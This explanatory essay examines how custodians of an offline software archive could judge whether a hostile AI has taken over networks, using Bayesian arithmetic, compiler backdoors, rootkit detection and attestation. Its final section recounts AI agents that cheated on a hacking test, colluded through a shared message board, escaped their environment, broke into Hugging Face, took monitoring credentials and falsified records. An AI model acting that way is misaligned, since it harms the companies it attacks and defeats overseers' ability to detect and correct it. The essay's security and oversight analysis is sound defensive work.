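# Judging whether a hostile AI has compromised computer infrastructure when the evidence may pass through systems it controls

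## Why is it circular to ask a suspect system whether it is compromised?

When someone breaks into a computer network, its operators usually look for signs of the break-in on the network itself. They read its machines' logs, watch for alarms from its security software and email colleagues to ask about the break-in. An intruder with enough control can alter the logs, silence the alarms and rewrite the emails. This is an old problem in computer security, but it gets much harder if the intruder is a hostile AI that has spread across many networks at once, because the AI may also control the channels people would use to compare their findings.

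Suppose the custodians of an offline archive keep known-good copies of operating systems and network software on disconnected drives, and have agreed to open the archive if a hostile AI takes over the networks outside. Rebuilding a hospital or a power company from these copies means switching off the systems it is running now, and a drive plugged into an infected machine may never be clean again. A caller tells the custodians that the takeover has happened. The status pages of the big network operators show nothing unusual, and two experts reply by email that the caller is mistaken. The custodians must decide whether to open the archive, but the call, the status pages and the replies all came over the networks that may be compromised.

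*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four tabletop exercises that RAND, an American research organisation, ran with officials, former officials and analysts playing the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knows who is behind it. A second briefing, set a week later, tells the players that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are spreading worldwide. Players in all four runs wanted backups to which they could reset critical infrastructure. In one run, some pointed out that such an AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, making ordinary channels unreliable. But the second briefing presented the AI agents' responsibility as a confirmed fact, so the players did not have to work out how anyone could have confirmed it.

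Written plans have a similar gap. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) details what to do once an AI is out of control, but its framework excludes detection and verification, although it calls both crucial.

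A system is *compromised* when an intruder can change what it does or what it reports. Control over reporting is the part that causes trouble for the custodians. *Telemetry* is the logs, readings and alerts that a system produces about itself. The *trust boundary* encloses everything an intruder controls once it has taken a given system. If the intruder takes the server that collects a company's logs, the boundary encloses every log on that server, including logs from machines the intruder never touched. *Trigger evidence* is evidence that people intend to use to justify a planned emergency step, such as opening the archive.

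Evidence is *out-of-band* when it travels by a channel that does not pass through the system in question. MITRE's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2024), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks and defences, recommends such channels for coordinating the response to a security incident, and gives messaging apps, encrypted phone lines and satellite links as examples. A companion entry for industrial plants, MITRE's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2019), advises operators to use one to check data from the main channel. A messaging app will often do for a break-in at a single company, but not against an intruder that may also control the phone networks, because the app's messages may pass through them. CSF Tools' *SC-37*, a US government security control, includes channels that depend less on shared networks, such as local access without a network, physically separate cables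 and the postal service. Whether a channel is out-of-band depends on how much the intruder controls, which is part of what the custodians are trying to find out.

### The arithmetic of an all-clear

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows exactly what goes wrong. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

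The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if the system is compromised than if it is clean. With C for "the system is compromised" and E for the observation, the rule reads:

P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Suppose the custodians start with a 1% probability of compromise, or odds of 1 to 99. (The figure is only an illustration, since there is no record of AI takeovers to count.) A clean network shows "all clear" on 95 of 100 checks and a nuisance warning on the other five. An intruder that wants to stay hidden has reason to reproduce that pattern, including the nuisance warnings. If it does, an all-clear is 95% likely whether or not the network is compromised, so seeing one multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves the probability at 1%. Repeating the check does not help, even a thousand times, because each all-clear multiplies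 the odds by 1 again.

The report regains some value only if the intruder imitates a healthy network less accurately. If a clumsy intruder lets warnings through, so that a compromised network shows all clear only 70% of the time, the ratio is 70/95, or about 0.74, and an all-clear lowers the probability of compromise from 1% to roughly 0.74%. If an overcautious intruder suppresses every warning, the ratio is 100/95, and an all-clear raises the probability to 1.05%. Both changes are small, and the custodians cannot tell from the screen which kind of intruder they would be dealing with.

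Suppose the custodians also have an independent probe that the intruder cannot reach. It raises an alarm 80% of the time when the network is compromised and 5% of the time when it is clean, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 80/5 = 16. An alarm raises the odds of compromise from 1:99 to 16:99, and the probability from 1% to about 14%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 10,000 networks, the 100 compromised ones set off 80 alarms and the 9,900 clean ones set off 495, so 80 of the 575 alarms are real. If the probe stays quiet, the likelihood ratio is 20/95 and the probability drops to about 0.2%. Either result changes the custodians' estimate, which the status page could not do.

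An alarm raises the probability of compromise to only 14%, even though the probe catches four intrusions in five, because intrusions are rare. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* explains that the false-alarm rate limits a detector in such cases. If the custodians' probe caught every intrusion but kept its 5% false-alarm rate, an alarm would raise the probability to only 17%. If it still missed one intrusion in five but had a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the probability would rise to 62%. Further probes can add evidence, provided they do not share a weakness. Whether any such probability justifies opening the archive depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

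Self-tests can still help detect random errors, as opposed to deliberate deception. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, describes a logic-puzzle island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. A visitor asks a man who is equally likely to be a knight or a fool whether he is a knight, and he says yes. A knight would certainly say yes and a fool would say it half the time, so the probability that he is a knight rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If he could also be a knave, with all three types equally likely, his answer gives the visitor no more reason to trust him, because a knave would certainly say yes too. The probabilities that he is a knight or a knave each rise from 1/3 to 2/5, the probability that he is a fool falls to 1/5, and the chance that his next answer is correct stays at 1/2.

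Running a self-test on a failing sensor is worthwhile because its errors aren't deliberate. The custodians are worried about an intruder that deceives on purpose. One question with a known answer would expose an intruder that had to lie every time, like the knave in a logic puzzle. But a real intruder can falsify only the few readings that matter, leave the rest correct, and pass any number of spot checks.

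### Faked alarms

A false all-clear keeps the archive shut when it should be open, but an intruder that controls a channel can also forge signs of compromise. It might do this to reach the archive. If the custodians respond by plugging their drives into machines the intruder already controls, it gains access to the one set of copies it could not touch before. It might also want to cause the disruption that an emergency response brings, or to set off so many false alarms that tired people ignore the real one.

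Let C now stand for a full takeover of the outside networks, and suppose that an intruder with a much smaller foothold could reach the probe's alarm line. The custodians judge that, even without a takeover, there is a 10% chance that somebody is forging the alarm. The probability of an alarm without a takeover then rises from 5% to 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 5%, or 14.5%. The probe is as accurate as before, but the custodians trust its alarm line less, so the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to about 5.5. The same alarm that raised their probability of a takeover to 14% now raises it to just over 5%.

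How much a forger could gain depends on how people would respond to the forged evidence. The most extreme measure on Gruetzemacher's scale of responses to a hostile AI is shutting down power and industrial production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. An intruder that could trigger this shutdown with forged evidence would not need to attack the grid. Gruetzemacher also holds that the response should still work when detection and verification are working poorly. That is reasonable against a fast-moving AI, but a forger can trigger a response that goes ahead on weak verification. Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents will often be easier to verify than small ones, which seems right for an AI that has already cut off the water but much less so for one that is waiting to act.

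Forged evidence could also point to the wrong culprit. Players in the RAND exercises found that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to move assertively against it, including around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. Smith and colleagues conclude that governments need faster ways to attribute attacks, but speed is not enough if the clues come from the intruder. Planted evidence against China could create conflict between the two governments whose cooperation the players thought essential.

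### The philosophers' version

Philosophers faced this problem before computers existed, mostly when asking whether people can trust their own senses and reasoning. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* credits the modern term to William Alston. An argument is epistemically circular when it defends the reliability of a source with premises that come from that same source. Such an argument need not be logically circular, because its premises need not include the claim that the source is reliable. For example, an engineer might defend a dashboard by listing a thousand correct readings, each checked on that same dashboard. "The dashboard is reliable" is not one of the premises, but the engineer could not defend the list for long without assuming it.

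Alston thought that, despite this circularity, the argument could still justify its conclusion if the source is in fact reliable, since its premises may then be justified. He objected that the same can be said of crystal balls. If the ball is reliable, its record will show that it is. Such an argument does not help the custodians tell trustworthy sources from the others, which is what they need to do.

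Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who has never tested her fuel gauge. Each day she reads "full" or "a quarter", believes it, and notes that the gauge and the tank agree. After enough days she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel called this bootstrapping and considered it plainly illegitimate. Stewart Cohen argued that the same problem affects every theory of knowledge that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable.

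In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum attributes Roxanne's mistake to the design of her inquiry. If she knows beforehand that her procedure can only produce results in the gauge's favor, those results cannot support it. Titelbaum compares this to a king who wants to know whether a jester is really a ladies' man, and orders him to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if not. The king will hear similar stories whether or not the jester is a ladies' man, so their likelihood ratio is 1.

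Barnett puts the mistake earlier, on the first day, when Roxanne believed a gauge she had no reason to trust. On this view, a source of unknown reliability deserves only limited belief on any subject, not only on itself. This diagnosis is more useful to the custodians because it implies that they cannot avoid the problem by asking the suspect network about the weather, or about the health of some other network, and trusting it there.

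If the custodians must know that a source is reliable before believing anything it reports, they can never establish that any source is reliable. They would need a second monitor to check the status page and a third to check the second, and eventually they would run out of monitors or return to one they had already used. The ancient sceptics knew this as the problem of the criterion.

The usual reply is that we have to start by trusting something without proof. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared such assumptions to hinges, which have to stay put for the door to turn. Crispin Wright argues that people are entitled to them without evidence, since nobody could think while refusing them all. Alston, for a time, defended them on practical grounds, because everyone has to form beliefs in some way and no alternative would be better proved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy fairly objects that this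 shows only that it is sensible to act as if the assumptions were true, which a sceptic never denied.

Engineers have reached much the same conclusion. NIST, the American standards agency, defines *roots of trust* as highly reliable hardware, firmware and software components that perform critical security functions, and adds that because they are "inherently trusted" they must be secure by design. This requirement has no real counterpart in Wittgenstein, because nobody is trying to undermine what we take for granted in ordinary perception. The custodians, however, may face an opponent that looks for whatever they have decided not to check.

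Some starting points require much more trust than others. Believing a status page means trusting the laptop that displays it, the network that carries it, the server that compiles it, the sensors behind the server and every supplier that can update any of them. A custodian who drives to a substation and reads an old mechanical meter trusts the meter, their own eyes and the assumption that nobody has swapped the meter. An intruder confined to networks can reach everything the status page depends on, but would need a person's help to reach the meter. However, the meter provides far less information, and none about a server in another city. The practical task is to find the starting point that requires the least trust and is hardest for the intruder to reach, among those that still bear on whether to open the archive.

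## Can software vouch for the machine it runs on?

It would be easiest to start with the suspect machine itself. The custodians could read the source code of its software, scan it for viruses or have it produce a signed report of what it is running. Each check relies on something it does not examine.

### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write *source code*, which people can read. A *compiler* translates it into an *executable*, the machine instructions that a processor runs. Anyone who audits source code assumes that the compiler translated it faithfully. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson explained in three steps how to exploit that assumption.

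The first step is a program that prints its own source code. It stores a copy of its text as data, then prints that text once as instructions and once as data. Such a program can also print any amount of extra code included in it.

The second step relies on programmers often writing a compiler in the language it compiles, so that each version has to be compiled by an earlier one. Thompson's example is the symbol \v, which stands for a vertical tab, character number 11. To add \v to the compiler, a programmer first has to write the number 11 in its source. Once the new compiler is installed, the programmer can replace the 11 with \v, because the installed compiler already translates \v as 11. Every later compiler then contains the number, even though it no longer appears in the source.

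In the third step, Thompson used a backdoor in place of the number. He added two pieces of code to the compiler. One recognised the source of the Unix login program and compiled it so that it accepted a secret password as well as the real one. The other recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces into the new compiler, using the self-printing trick. He compiled this modified source once, installed the result and restored the original source. Anyone who then recompiled the clean compiler source got a bugged compiler, which in turn produced a bugged login program. Reading the source of either program would not reveal the backdoor, because neither contained any trace of it.

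Cox (2023), in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, asked Thompson for the code for his compiler attack, which consists of 99 lines and a 20-line script, and ran it. Thompson had tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs in the 1970s. They noticed something odd only because a bug, which a more careful attacker would have avoided, made the compiler grow when it compiled itself. Thompson had also doctored the disassembler, the tool that turns an executable back into readable instructions, so inspecting the executable with the machine's own tools would have failed.

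Thompson warned that any program that handles other programs could carry such an attack. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, using an ordinary build tool that never reads source code. NixOS, a version of Linux, builds everything else from a small set of ready-made programs. The researchers tampered with one copy of the tool in that set, then built a complete graphical installer from unmodified source. No functional test failed, even though 3,790 of the 3,791 installer programs that they could start from the command line carried their harmless marker. The exception was the Firefox browser, whose build skips that tool.

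### What Cohen proved

If reading source code is not enough, perhaps a scanner could examine the executables. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no scanner can do this perfectly. Suppose someone has a detector D that takes any program and always reports correctly whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects others. An attacker can then write a program V that runs D on V itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

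- If D reports that V is a virus, V infects nothing, so D is wrong.
- If D reports that V is not a virus, V infects another program, so D is wrong again.

D therefore cannot exist, however clever its designer.

The proof rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but it allows one that makes mistakes and, as Cohen pointed out, one that detects a particular virus. As Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". A scanner that rejects everything except a short list of approved programs will reject V without having to predict what V does, though it will also reject a great deal of harmless software. The proof also doesn't affect a byte-by-byte comparison between a file and a known-good copy, which the custodians' archive makes possible.

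Cohen also warned that an attacker who knows a particular detection scheme can design a virus to evade it. An intruder with a copy of the custodians' scanner can keep changing its own code until the scanner no longer flags it. A clean result from a widely available scanner is therefore weak evidence that a capable intruder is absent, even if nobody has tampered with the scanner.

He also proposed that defenders counter Thompson's compiler by rewriting the login program and the compiler so thoroughly that the "best AI program of the day" could not recognise them in the time it takes to compile them. That standard was easy to meet in 1984 but is a poor one against a hostile AI in 2026. The tool that Malka and colleagues used also works without recognising source code.

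### Rootkits and the clean disc

A scanner normally finds files by requesting a list of them from the operating system. A *rootkit* is malicious software that hides by intercepting this list, deleting its own entries and passing on the rest unchanged, so the scanner never checks the rootkit's files. Wang, Beck and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster*, infected a machine with Hacker Defender, then a popular Windows rootkit, and ran a commercial antivirus scanner that had the right signatures for it, but the scanner found nothing.

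Their tool, GhostBuster, detects a rootkit by looking for the files it hides. It first lists the machine's files through the possibly infected operating system. The user then restarts the machine from a clean CD, so that the rootkit isn't running, and lists the files on the same disk again. If a file appears only on the second list, something was hiding it.

The researchers tested GhostBuster on 12 real programs that hid files, settings or running processes, and it exposed all of them, although they used quite different methods. On seven of eight test machines, the comparison with the CD produced two or fewer false alarms, mostly log files and temporary files that had changed between the scans. The eighth machine produced seven, which fell to two when the researchers switched off one background service. Combining GhostBuster with an ordinary scanner makes a rootkit harder to conceal, because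 GhostBuster can detect it if it hides and the scanner can recognise it if it doesn't.

The user still has to trust the CD, the computer that made it, and everything in the suspect machine that the CD's software depends on, including the firmware (the built-in code that starts the machine) and the disk drive's controller. Wang and colleagues listed firmware, video-card memory and boot sectors among the hiding places their tool did not search. Restarting the machine also erases any code that exists only in memory. To catch such code, they deliberately crashed Windows and examined the memory it saved, but they expected that future rootkits might remove their traces first. Files that an intruder leaves visible under innocent names produce no discrepancy.

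GhostBuster was built for the Windows of 2005 and is now obsolete, but forensic investigators still routinely apply its principle by examining suspect disks from a separate, clean system. The custodians' archive could supply such a system. They should copy it onto a disc that the suspect machine cannot write to and leave the archive drive unplugged. Any hidden files they then found would be strong evidence of an intrusion. Finding none would be weaker evidence that the machine is clean, because the comparison misses many places.

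### Compiling the compiler twice

Software on a clean disc can still be compromised if the compiler that produced it was compromised, which is Thompson's problem again. David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), developed a short 1998 internet posting by Henry Spencer into a method that uses a second, unrelated compiler to check the first.

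Call the suspect compiler A, its published source code s and the second compiler T. Write c(s, X) for the executable that results when compiler X compiles s. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the check goes as follows:

1. Compile s with A and confirm that the result is A again, so c(s, A) = A. A compiler with Thompson's backdoor can pass this test. The purpose is to make sure that the build is repeatable.
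2. Compile s with T. Call the result B, so B = c(s, T).
3. Compile s again, this time with B, to get c(s, B).
4. Compare c(s, B) with A, bit by bit.

A and B will contain different instructions, because different compilers produced them. But if A, like B, carries out the procedure that s describes, the two should turn the same input into the same output. Compiling s with B should then give exactly what compiling s with A gives, which is A. If A contains a backdoor that is not in s, the final comparison will fail, because A was not used to make B and so B will not contain the backdoor.

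Wheeler also covered compilers built by a different "parent" compiler, by using the parent's source in the first compilation. He gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers. One was GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. Another was a Lisp compiler that he had deliberately corrupted, and the check detected the corruption.

The person running the check must trust T, as well as the machine that runs the compilations and the program that compares the results. But T can be slow and have few features, and it can even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect this job. The defender can also choose T after the attacker has acted, or write a new one and keep it secret.

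A match means that A is clean or that A and T have the same backdoor. Suppose the custodians think there is a 1% chance that A has a backdoor and, if it does, a 5% chance that the intruder put the same one in T. A clean compiler always matches, so the likelihood ratio of a match is 0.05, and the probability that A has a backdoor falls to about 0.05%. If they raise the second estimate from 5% to 50%, the probability falls only to about 0.5%. A low second estimate would be justified if T had been on a disconnected drive since before the hostile AI existed, so the archive is a good place to look for T.

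*Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) objects that double-compiling needs at least one trusted compiler, so it lowers the risk without removing it. The objection is correct, but the arithmetic suggests that lowering the risk can still help a lot. Wheeler adds on his website that passing the test proves only that the source describes the executable, so somebody still has to read the source to check that the compiler is harmless.

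Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a clean starting point for building other software, applied the method by rebuilding the compiler on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC, and got identical results. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three systems were closely related. The attack by Malka and colleagues exploits this kind of overlap. If both sides of the comparison use the same poisoned build tool, both results contain the same backdoor and match.

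### Rebuilding everything else

Double-compiling checks a compiler, and *reproducible builds* apply a similar comparison to all the other software on a system. Developers set up the build process so that the same source and build instructions always produce a bit-for-bit identical executable. Anyone can then rebuild a program and check whether it matches the published one. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) traces interest in the idea back to Thompson's lecture and reports that the developers of Tor Browser, a privacy tool, adopted the practice because they feared targeted attacks on their users.

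Reproducing an executable exactly is difficult because executables pick up accidental details such as the build date or a file name. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, studied more than 709,000 builds of NixOS software from 2017 to 2023. Between 69% and 91% of the packages were identical when rebuilt, depending on the version of the collection, and embedded dates caused about 15% of the failures. So even in a well-run project, a mismatch usually has an innocent cause. It is a reason to investigate further, but far from enough reason to open an archive.

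Two builds can match and still contain the same backdoor. *Nix* (2026) points out that the NixOS study downloaded its build tools ready-made, but argues that rebuilding them would hardly have changed the results, since 99.99% of the build environments were reproducible. That is a fair argument about how often builds repeat, but it doesn't establish that they are clean, because Malka and colleagues showed a year later that a poisoned starting set of tools reproduces its backdoor perfectly every time.

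The remedy is to shrink the starting set until people can inspect it. GNU Guix, another Linux-based system, has cut its own to a few hundred bytes, from which it builds its compilers and other tools using readable source. Such a rebuild still relies on the hardware, the system that runs the first steps and whoever reads the source. If several organisations rebuild the same program, they also have to tell the custodians out-of-band whether their results match. The bigger gap in 2026 may be that so few people compare results at all. Cox estimated in 2023 that, even for open-source systems such as Linux, "approximately no one" was checking.

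None of this shows what a particular hospital server is running today. Its operators may have installed a clean program, and an intruder may have replaced it last week.

### Timing the answer

In *attestation*, a machine produces a signed or timed proof of what software it is running. Timed attestation needs no special hardware. Its best-known example is Pioneer, which Arvind Seshadri and colleagues presented in 2005.

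In Pioneer, a trusted computer called the verifier sends the suspect machine a random number. The suspect machine must compute a checksum, a short number that depends on every part of the code being checked, including the checksum program itself. The random number determines the order in which the program reads memory, so an intruder cannot work out the result in advance. An intruder that has altered the code can keep a clean copy elsewhere and compute the checksum from that, but redirecting each read to the copy takes extra instructions, which slow the answer. So the verifier accepts the answer only if it is correct and fast enough. Once the small checking program has passed, it can check a larger program and start it.

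Suppose each step of the honest computation takes 10 nanoseconds and redirecting a read adds 1 nanosecond. Over 50 million steps, the honest machine finishes in half a second and the altered one takes 50 milliseconds longer. That difference is easy to measure over a short cable, but much harder to measure across a busy network whose delays vary by as much.

The verifier's owner has to know exactly which processor the suspect machine has and how fast it runs. The owner must also trust that nobody can write a faster version of the checksum program and that the machine is not getting help. In the example, an outside computer slightly more than 10% faster could forge the answer in time if messages took almost no time to travel back and forth. A hostile AI that has taken over many machines would have plenty of faster ones, so the custodians would have to disconnect the suspect machine from every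 network and switch off its radios before testing it.

Wang and colleagues noted another limit of software-based attestation. It compares the operating system's code with a known-good version, but most Windows rootkits of the time did not change that code and instead attached themselves the way legitimate add-ons do. The approach has since become less common on ordinary computers. Modern processors constantly change their speed, which makes it hard to know how long an uncompromised machine should take to answer, and manufacturers have focused on hardware that signs its answers.

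### Signed reports

Most recent PCs and servers contain a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module or TPM, that can keep a record of how the machine started. Under *measured boot*, each piece of software takes a fingerprint of the next piece before starting it. The fingerprint comes from a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short number in such a way that nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same number. The chip then updates a register:

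new value = H(old value ‖ fingerprint)

H is the hash function and ‖ means the two numbers are joined end to end. Until the machine restarts, software can change this register only by adding further fingerprints, so it cannot set the register to a value of its choice. If malware replaces part of the operating system, the preceding piece records the malware's fingerprint before the malware runs. To hide this, the malware would have to find an input that brings the register back to the expected value, which a sound hash function makes infeasible.

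*Remote attestation* lets an outsider read the register. A verifier sends a fresh random number, so the machine cannot replay an old answer. The chip signs the number and the register's value with a private key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate for the key, and compares the register's value with the one that known-good software would produce.

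This is much better evidence than a status page, because an intruder that controls all the ordinary software still cannot sign a false value. But somebody has to trust the first piece of code in the chain, since nothing fingerprints it before it runs, and somebody has to supply the list of good values. The record also mostly covers start-up, so an intruder that later breaks into an approved program through a flaw in it doesn't change the register.

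The signature's reliability also depends on whether the key is secret, the manufacturer is honest and competent, and the signature scheme is mathematically sound. Each of these has come into question in the past two years.

Recent server processors can sign similar reports about protected areas of memory that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. In *TEE.fail* (2026), work made public in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used physical access to fully updated Intel servers to extract attestation keys, with which they could sign false reports. In its response, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists several recent generations of its Xeon server processors as affected and repeats that it does not claim to protect against physical attacks of this type.

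A hostile AI confined to networks could not do this without human help. But a key is just a number that anyone who has it can copy, so one dishonest technician would be enough to let machines elsewhere pass as genuine until verifiers stopped accepting that key. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to check where a server is as well as what it signs. The custodians can therefore put more trust in a signed report if they know who has had physical access to the machine.

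The manufacturer is also a single point of failure. Chuang and colleagues note that Intel's attestation, for both of the protection systems they broke, depends on one component that Intel signs. The blog Unmitigated Risk reports that in February 2025 Google found AMD processors using an insecure hash in the signature check on their microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, so malicious microcode could pass as AMD's own. Tampering during manufacture would undermine the attestation report at a level below even the microcode.

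The mathematics of encryption is another possible weakness. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that in November 2026 Google DeepMind's AI agents found weaknesses in RSA encryption and signatures with old 1024-bit keys, but not with the keys of 2048 bits or more now in general use. Late that month, rumours spread that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA as well, but The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that they did not prove true.

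Newer schemes have also raised concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that on 3 December 2026 Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, a digital signature standard that Intel's attestation also relies on. The day before, American agencies and a group of large companies had urged everyone to adopt cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. But Anthropic had just published an algorithm that reduced Anthropic's own long-term confidence in two of these quantum-resistant standards, though the algorithm poses no practical threat to them at the key sizes in use.

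No public result lets anyone forge a modern attestation signature by mathematics alone. But the AI that worries the custodians may have knowledge that the public lacks. Mowshowitz reports that unpublished discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the December warnings, so AI had already found things that outsiders could not check.

A method of forging signatures would probably work on every machine of the same type. Suppose the custodians put the chance that an intruder has such a method at 10%, and start as before with a 1% probability of a takeover. If one server passes attestation, the probability of a takeover falls to about 0.1%. If a thousand servers of the same type pass, it is still about 0.1%, because an intruder that can forge one report can forge them all.

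## How have hidden intrusions come to light, including one carried out by AI agents?

People have caught some intruders who got past code signing, virus scanners and careful audits. The case closest to the custodians' problem dates from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. Investigators reconstructed what had happened largely from records that the agents could reach, and the agents had falsified some of them.

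The agents were trying to cheat on a test called ExploitGym, not to seize anyone's infrastructure. In each task, an AI must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that could not pass honestly kept looking for another way to pass, and some had enough computing budget to search for days.

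OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline, but the agents all fetched software from one internal store, Artifactory, and began leaving notes for each other there. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

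Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the worker machines that process Hugging Face's datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging.

### Three alerts

OpenAI's monitoring produced alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. On 27 June a security tool detected a port sweep inside the research network, in which something was trying many machines in turn to see which services would answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also saw that the agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, although agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before.

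The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it went down late on 4 July, and an alert the next day led to a second investigation. This time responders found a user account, repositories and command-running add-ons that nobody had authorised. They recognised that Artifactory had been taken over at administrator level, took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. A fresh copy of Artifactory was running by 6 July, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had found another way onto the internet. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, although the responders of 27 June had identified it.

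The third alert, just after noon (UTC) on 19 July, concerned unusual requests to the systems that manage accounts and permissions. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 secrets from a store that also held credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If the agents had taken those credentials a week earlier, responders would have had much less reason to treat a lack of alerts as a sign that nothing was wrong.

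None of the three alerts was about the break-in at Hugging Face, which had ended six days before the last alert. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The detectors had worked on 27 June and 5 July, but people misinterpreted the results.

It is easy to see how this happened. Staff who run a test of hacking ability expect to see port sweeps. Suppose that agents keeping within bounds set off this alert in half of all runs, and agents breaking out set it off in nine runs out of ten. The likelihood ratio is then 90/50, or 1.8, and a 1% suspicion of a breakout rises to just under 2%. Now suppose the same alert comes from an accounting department, where ordinary work sets it off only 0.5% of the time. The ratio is 180, and the same 1% suspicion rises to about 65%. (All these figures are invented.)

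But the responders of 27 June had seen more than a port sweep. They had also seen a message board among agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, which should almost never appear in a test that is going to plan. They traced the activity to ExploitGym and seem to have treated that origin as a reason to think it harmless.

OpenAI has since extended a system that reads its models' written reasoning and pages staff about dangerous behaviour. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is believable because these agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the system may work less well on an AI that knows people read its reasoning.

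### Two companies compare their records

Hugging Face had caught the intrusion separately. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a language model that sorts through the company's security telemetry had picked out several signals, and the connection between them revealed the attack. The company could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose they were or which model they ran on.

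Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. An outside supplier's model could be just as unavailable to the custodians in an emergency, and the supplier's network might be among the systems they need to judge.

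The victim's evidence depended on records that the attackers had left behind. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes at length a later Hugging Face timeline that covers about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. Hugging Face reconstructed them from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs. An intruder more concerned with hiding might have wiped those logs or filled them with false entries.

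On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, only to ask whether its own data was safe. The alert of 19 July then led OpenAI's staff to an account on an outside storage service where the agents had been keeping stolen files. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to have them replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for that intrusion.

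Hugging Face then reported two more matches from its investigation, the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

OpenAI concluded from the credential match only that the two incidents might be the same. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where another intruder could have found them too. The storage account was much stronger evidence, because two unrelated attackers would hardly ever use the same one. Suppose OpenAI's staff had initially thought there was a 1% chance that their agents were Hugging Face's attackers. If unrelated intruders would hold the same credentials 5% of the time, the credential match has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the probability to about 17%. If they would share a storage account only once in 1,000 cases, the storage account match then raises it to 99.5%.

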